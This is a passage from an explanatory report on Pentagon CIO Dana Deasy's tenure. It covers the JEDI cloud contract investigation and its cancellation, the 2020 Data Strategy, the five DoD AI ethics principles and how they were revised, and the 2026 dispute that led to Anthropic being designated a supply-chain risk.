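The investigators did find serious mistakes. After the award, the department had improperly sent Amazon 13 internal reports on Microsoft's proposal. Officials discovered this on the day of Deasy's hearing, when Amazon submitted 265 questions that included details from the reports. The investigators also upheld ethics allegations against Deap Ubhi, a former product manager at the Defense Digital Service whose dealings with Amazon had drawn complaints, and Stacy Cummings, an acquisition official accused of working on JEDI while holding a financial interest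 in Microsoft.

The DoD Office of Inspector General could only partly determine whether the White House influenced the award. The evaluators and contracting officials reported no outside pressure, and the investigators believed no senior defense leader had pressured them over the award. But department lawyers cited a presidential communications privilege and stopped several senior witnesses from discussing contacts with the White House. The White House later offered written answers but would not say how many questions it would allow. The investigators refused the offer and said they could not determine the full extent of those contacts.

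Deasy told the investigators that he knew nothing of the reported call to Mattis, and Mattis could not recall it. Deasy had also led a review of JEDI for Esper, with five meetings between July and September 2019. He described the meetings as lessons on what a cloud is, why troops needed it and how the department had written its requirements, and said that Esper "never came close" to the choice of vendor. Esper said that the review was his own decision, but a lawyer stopped him from answering when the investigators asked whether Trump had told him to conduct it.

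A defense official told Courthouse News that the report confirmed that the process was fair and lawful and that the White House had not influenced the evaluators. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called JEDI "the poster child for a procurement gone wrong" in *IG Report Shows Just How Problematic the JEDI Contract Process Has Been*. The official's claim about the evaluators fits the evidence, but it remains unresolved whether the White House pressured the evaluators' superiors, a question Deasy's testimony had also left open.

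### Cancellation and replacement

Deasy said that the department had begun building the JEDI environment on December 12, 2019, according to MilitarySpot's *DoD's CIO Explains Advancements in Digital Modernization* (2019). By then, Amazon had challenged the award in the Court of Federal Claims. On February 13, 2020, the court ordered the department to stop because it found that Amazon was likely to show that the department had wrongly evaluated one part of Microsoft's proposal.

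The department reviewed the bids and chose Microsoft again that September, but the lawsuit continued. In November, Deasy was still defending the contract in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, according to i360Gov's *DOD's Deasy continues to defend JEDI to skeptics*. He argued that the 2018 requirements remained sound because parity with commercial services would keep the technology current.

His successors disagreed, and on July 6, 2021, less than six months after Deasy left, the department cancelled JEDI, saying the contract no longer met its needs. It replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) and in December 2022 awarded contracts to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The four companies compete for individual orders worth up to $9 billion in total, and the work is due to run until June 2028.

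JWCC kept much of what Deasy had wanted, including service at all three classification levels and at the tactical edge. The department dropped JEDI's reliance on a single vendor, which had caused much of the opposition. Deasy had expected to add other general-purpose providers after learning from JEDI, so the change was partly in when they would join. Starting with several companies might have avoided some of the delay, although a losing bidder could still have sued.

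### What the delay cost AI

More than four years passed between the request for JEDI bids and the JWCC awards. Nobody has produced a convincing estimate of how much this hindered the department's AI work, and the evidence from the JAIC's projects is mixed.

Individual tools could go ahead without JEDI. The helicopter engine model ran on the regiment's own network and on laptops. During the pandemic, the JAIC built a system for U.S. Northern Command that helped National Guard teams manage supplies and respond to panic buying. Deasy said the system went from concept to code in only weeks, according to Vergun.

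The delay probably did more harm to the JAIC's common foundation of shared data and tools. In September 2020, Deasy still described the center as laying the groundwork for it. While JEDI was stalled, the JAIC changed its plans and turned to Cloud One, an existing Air Force service, so that it had somewhere to build.

JEDI cannot explain all of the slow progress, however, because a working cloud would not have fixed the center's weak authority and staff turnover.

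### The 2020 Data Strategy

Cloud computing also does little for AI if the data is mislabeled or its owners refuse to share it. The department addressed these problems in its Data Strategy of October 2020, which set seven goals for all military data. The JAIC's helicopter project, which combined flight recordings with repair records, illustrates what each goal requires of a dataset for machine learning.

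| Goal | What it would require of the helicopter data |
|---|---|
| Visible | Developers can find out that the flight and repair records exist. |
| Accessible | Authorized developers can obtain the records without negotiating a special arrangement each time. |
| Understandable | Descriptions explain the units, fault codes and sensor readings. |
| Linked | An engine's serial number connects its flights to its later repairs. |
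| Trustworthy | Developers can trace where the records came from and judge how accurate they are. |
| Interoperable | Different units and services record the same information in compatible forms. |
| Secure | Only authorized people can see or change the records. |

A model trained on the helicopter regiment's miscoded repair records could have learned to predict the wrong fault, no matter how much computing power it had. The goals can also conflict, because opening data to more developers makes it harder to secure.

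One of the strategy's guiding principles concerned data for training AI, which the department expected to become one of its most valuable digital assets. But the strategy left the military services and agencies to write their own plans for reaching its goals, so progress depended heavily on the same organizations that had kept their data separate.

Deasy's influence on the data strategy is clearer in its direction than in its text. In October 2019, when the Chief Management Officer was still responsible for data, Deasy told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the department was deciding where its chief data officer belonged. He also promised to strengthen its data policies and called data "a strategic asset", an idea that became the strategy's first principle. By the time the strategy appeared, the chief data officer, David Spirk, worked under Deasy. Norquist issued the strategy, and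 Deasy left office about three months later, before most of it had been carried out.

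## What did Deasy say about the risks and ethics of military AI, and what became of the 2020 principles?

Deasy warned mainly that China and Russia would adopt military AI faster than the United States. He said much less about how the systems could go wrong, and relied mostly on the military's existing testing, training and legal discipline to prevent failures. In February 2020 he announced five ethical principles for AI, which the Defense Innovation Board had proposed and Defense Secretary Mark Esper had adopted. The department does not appear to have repealed them, but its January 2026 AI strategy left out ethics. That year the department also excluded the AI company Anthropic from its supply chain after a dispute over which military uses a supplier may forbid.

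### Falling behind China

In his December 2018 testimony, Deasy repeated the AI strategy's warning about Chinese and Russian investment and concluded that the department had to adopt AI to "prevail on future battlefields". At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in October 2019, Senator Joe Manchin asked whether the new strategy and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) were "meaningful enough" to prevent China from achieving its goal of being the dominant country in AI by 2030. Deasy thought they were, but said the department would have to keep moving "with more urgency".

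Manchin then asked whether the people around Deasy were worried enough. Deasy replied that the subject came up regularly with the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary and the heads of the services, and that they "task me quite strongly" to prove that the department was fielding AI aggressively. He did not compare American and Chinese military AI for the senators, although Manchin suggested Deasy might say more in a secure meeting. Deasy also did not mention his superiors asking him to prove that the systems were safe.

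### Companies that refuse the Pentagon

Senator Dan Sullivan raised a different worry about China. Google had withdrawn from Project Maven, the drone-video project, and Sullivan accepted that companies could turn down Pentagon work. But he objected to those that did so and then worked for China, and he asked how Congress should deal with them.

Deasy answered that the problem was "much broader than just Google", because every large company the department did business with was also active in China. He wanted the department to write its contracts more carefully, especially on intellectual property. Suppliers with Chinese business would have to keep the department's data, and any systems they built for it, behind a firewall. He said Congress could help by making sure the department bought technology on those terms.

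Deasy's advice was sensible, but it did not answer Sullivan's question. A firewall clause binds only a company that signs the contract, and Deasy proposed nothing for a company that rejects the Pentagon and sells to Beijing.

Earlier in the hearing, Deasy told Manchin that the weak points behind past data breaches were mostly at smaller subcontractors, not the main suppliers. He thought the department should use independent assessors instead of letting suppliers assess their own security.

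### "Empower, not replace"

Deasy promised in 2018 that the military would use AI to "empower, not replace, those who serve". He might have meant that AI would not take service members' jobs, or that a person would always make certain decisions. He did not say which decisions, if any, had to stay with people.

He was equally brief about safety. He told the House subcommittee that the JAIC was working with the Defense Innovation Board on principles for military AI, and presented this as a sign of the department's attention to "both short-term and long-term AI safety". Short-term safety usually means preventing errors and accidents in systems that people already use, while long-term safety usually concerns far more capable systems that people might fail to control. Deasy defined neither term and named no project or budget for either. When senators asked him about safe and ethical AI ten months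 later, he did not mention the long term.

### Would the old safeguards work?

The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked Deasy in writing what structures, processes and policies the department needed to use AI ethically and safely in its military missions. He replied that the department had been through many technological changes, and that its established methods had an "enduring and beneficial relevance" for AI. The department already tested new equipment, trained people to use it in realistic exercises, and expected them to obey the law.

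Deasy added that the JAIC was working with the services, the combatant commands and the intelligence agencies on policies to ensure that the department "rigorously validated" every AI tool it developed. The JAIC would also collect lessons from tools in use and share them. On international norms, he wrote that the department was encouraging its allies to adopt AI safely and ethically, and that the JAIC belonged to national and international standards bodies.

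The strongest objection is that a machine-learning system can fail in ways that older tests miss. Engineers can test a conventional program against the rules they wrote for it, but a learned model has no written rule for most of what it does, so it may perform well on thousands of test images and then fail on one that differs slightly from its training data. RAND had already found the department's testing methods inadequate for AI. *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* (Klare, 2020) reported analysts' fears that the flaws behind a harmful result would be very hard to find and trace. Even the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* acknowledged "much we do not know" about the consequences of using AI in different settings, or about how new systems would interact with old ones.

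The department partly accepted this. When it adopted the principles, it still called its existing ethical framework an enduring foundation for any technology, but acknowledged that AI "raises new ethical ambiguities and risks", according to the department's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. That was a better answer than Deasy's. A military used to testing its equipment does have an advantage, but his case depended on new validation policies that the JAIC had not finished writing.

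### How the Board wrote the principles

The AI strategy had promised ethical principles, and Jim Mattis, then Defense Secretary, asked the Defense Innovation Board, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, to draft them in 2018. The Board held two public listening sessions, three meetings with AI specialists and two practical exercises with defense officials. It also interviewed dozens of people, including ethicists, human rights experts and venture capitalists, and took written comments from the public. A working group inside the department, which included representatives of partner countries, met 13 times. The Board described this as a 12-month process and the department as a 15-month one, perhaps because they counted from different dates.

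The Board delivered its proposal on October 31, 2019, ten days after the date on Deasy's written answers to senators. It also recommended a dozen technical and organizational measures, according to Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019). The Board cautioned that the principles would apply differently to different uses of AI, and that one principle might override another in some situations.

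### What each principle requires

Esper's department announced the adopted version on February 24, 2020. The principles cover both combat and other work. Suppose the military has a program that scans drone video and marks vehicles that may be carrying weapons, so that an analyst can look more closely. The five principles would apply to it as follows:

1. Responsible: people must use appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for developing, deploying and using the system. An analyst would check the marked vehicle before anyone acted on it, and an officer could not blame the software for a decision to strike.
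2. Equitable: the department must take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. If most of the training video came from one desert region, the developers would check whether the program mistook ordinary farm trucks elsewhere for military vehicles.
3. Traceable: the relevant staff must understand the technology and how the department developed it, with data sources and methods that others can audit. After a mistake, investigators could find out which videos had trained the program and who had labeled them.
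4. Reliable: the system must have well-defined uses, and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life. A program tested only on clear daytime video would need new tests before anyone relied on it at night.
5. Governable: the department must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. If the program suddenly began marking every bus as a threat, its operators could switch it off and return to watching the video themselves.

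The principles do not set a maximum error rate for the drone program or specify how long the analyst must look. The department would have to set such limits separately for each system.

### What changed before adoption

The department changed the Board's text before adopting it. Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's director, attributed most of the changes to lawyers and said the final version kept "the spirit and intent" of the proposal, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*.

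The most disputed change concerned shutting systems down. The Board had called for "human or automated" deactivation of a system that behaved in unintended ways, a compromise after debate over whether to require that a human be able to do it. The department removed those words and kept only the ability to deactivate. The Board's version would also have allowed a purely automatic shutdown, so the change matters less than it appears to. But the adopted text no longer mentions a human, which is easy to miss. Klare, for example, described the principle as giving the power to "human operators".

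The Board wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as for their development, deployment and use. The department dropped "outcomes", a less noticed change that may matter more. After a mistaken strike, the victims' families and Congress would ask about the outcome first. An official could argue that responsibility for using a system includes responsibility for its results, but the Board's wording would have settled the point.

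Shanahan pointed out that another change broadened the principles. The Board had asked that "technical experts" understand the department's AI, while the final version covers all "relevant personnel". In the drone example, that could include the analyst as well as the engineers.

### The February 2020 briefing

Deasy and Shanahan presented the principles to reporters at the Pentagon on the day of the announcement. Deasy said Esper had directed him to adopt them formally. He called AI the department's top priority in modernizing its technology and said the principles continued its long history of adopting new technology ethically, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*.

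Deasy's most specific remarks were about data, and they described an AI risk more precisely than he had to Congress. "We need to be very thoughtful about where that data is coming from," he said in Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020). He explained that developers also had to know how others had used the data before, because that earlier use could introduce unintended bias and lead an algorithm to an unwanted result. A committee would write further guidance on collecting data, building and testing algorithms, and training operators to notice unintended effects.

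Shanahan talked more about rival powers. He believed that the first nation to master AI would prevail on future battlefields, and contrasted the American principles with Russian and Chinese uses of AI that raised "serious concerns about human rights". He admitted that writing the principles had been "the easy part". He had hired an AI ethicist, as promised, and she would help bring officials together to work out how to apply them.

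### Who was responsible for what

The Board consulted the public and wrote the proposal, the department's lawyers revised it, and Esper made the decision. Deasy supervised the JAIC, which had advised the Board and would coordinate how the department applied the principles. Schmidt praised both Deasy and Shanahan as "champions of this effort" in an official announcement, but such praise is weak evidence of what Deasy contributed to the text. He was most clearly responsible for turning the principles into working rules, and he left office less than 11 months after Esper adopted them.

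### Vague wording and no enforcement

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", meaning they might improve the Pentagon's image without changing its conduct. She particularly objected to the word "appropriate", which people could interpret many ways. Shanahan replied that the principles were deliberately broad because specific restrictions could become outdated and constrain soldiers, according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*.

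Shanahan had a good reason to avoid rules about particular algorithms, because algorithms change quickly. But the department could have required a person to approve certain decisions. Such a rule need not mention any technology, so it would not soon go out of date.

He also said the principles were helping to win back support from technology companies after the Google protests. This is some evidence for Suchman's suspicion, although principles can improve both an organization's reputation and its behavior.

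Enforcement was the other weakness. Shanahan wanted to add "non-obligatory language" to contracts, asking companies how they planned to follow the principles. "I'm not suggesting enforcement at the beginning of it," he told reporters. The two officials said the department would not field any tool that failed to meet the principles. That would be a serious safeguard if someone had the power to reject a tool, but they would not tell Nextgov who was leading the implementation plan and acknowledged that the department had yet to define responsible AI.

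Klare was more hopeful about the text than Suchman. He thought the principles could greatly reduce the risks if the department trained its staff in them and contractors followed them. He noted that only the last principle dealt directly with an autonomous weapon taking unintended and possibly lethal action. In May 2020 he judged that the department had barely begun to apply the principles, while it was buying AI weapons at top speed.

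### From principles to policy

The next administration kept the principles and built on them. In July 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin promised that the department would "immediately adjust, improve, or even disable" any AI system that did not behave as intended, according to Breaking Defense's *SecDef Austin commits US to responsible AI* (2021). His promise was close to the governable principle. The department issued a memo on responsible AI that year and published the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway in 2022. The plan covered governance, training, collaboration and management of AI systems throughout their lives, according to the Department of the Air Force.

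In January 2023 the department revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The revised directive kept the 2012 requirement for appropriate human judgment and added that AI in these weapons had to be consistent with the five principles. This made the principles part of approving weapons, but the directive still did not ban autonomous weapons or define how much judgment was appropriate.

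The United States also promoted similar ideas abroad. In November 2023, Sasha Baker, the under secretary for policy, described an international declaration on responsible military AI as a continuation of the department's ethical principles and weapons policy, according to the 315th Airlift Wing.

### Are the principles still in force?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the emphasis in January 2026 with a new strategy for an "AI-first" military. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) described its main elements as seven leading projects, more computing power and strong demands for access to data. Defense One (2026) found that the six-page document did not mention ethical use and presented the idea of AI responsibility as suspect. The department had adopted the principles during President Trump's first term, which Hegseth credited in his memo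 with establishing the military's lead in AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

techdatorom's *Hegseth vows to purge woke influences from military AI development* (2026) reported that Hegseth said in a speech that month, "Gone are the days of equitable AI". He was attacking diversity policies, whereas the 2020 principle concerned unintended bias in AI systems. A drone program that cannot tell a farm truck from a missile launcher is a military problem regardless of one's views on diversity. Still, a program manager who heard the speech might hesitate to spend money on anything called equitable.

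The five principles probably remain official policy. The Department of Defense still has its 2020 announcement online, in an archive with a general notice that some contents may be outdated. Neither that notice nor a strategy that omits the subject cancels the policy. The Department of the Air Force also lists the 2021 memo and the implementation plan on an undated page of AI guidance. But none of this shows that the Department of Defense was still applying the principles in 2026.

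### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language, and the company refused on February 26. Hegseth then formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026) notes that the government usually gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments. On March 6 the department's Chief Information Officer, the holder of Deasy's old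 post, ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The 2020 principles could not have settled this dispute, because they do not mention surveillance and they require appropriate judgment without ruling out lethal autonomous weapons. Anthropic's terms were therefore stricter than the department's ethics policy. The department could reasonably argue that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, and Anthropic that a company may refuse to sell its product for uses it considers dangerous, especially where little law covers AI.

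The courts disagreed about the government's response. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling let the Pentagon stop buying Claude but not punish Anthropic more widely, for example by telling military contractors to end unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's separate challenge under a 2018 procurement law. By two votes to one, the judges found "ample support" for the department's view that continuing to use Claude in its systems posed a national security risk. Anthropic was considering its next step (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

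Other companies, including SpaceX, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google, accepted the department's terms and agreed to "lawful operational use" of their technology in classified settings, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Google had withdrawn from Project Maven in 2018.
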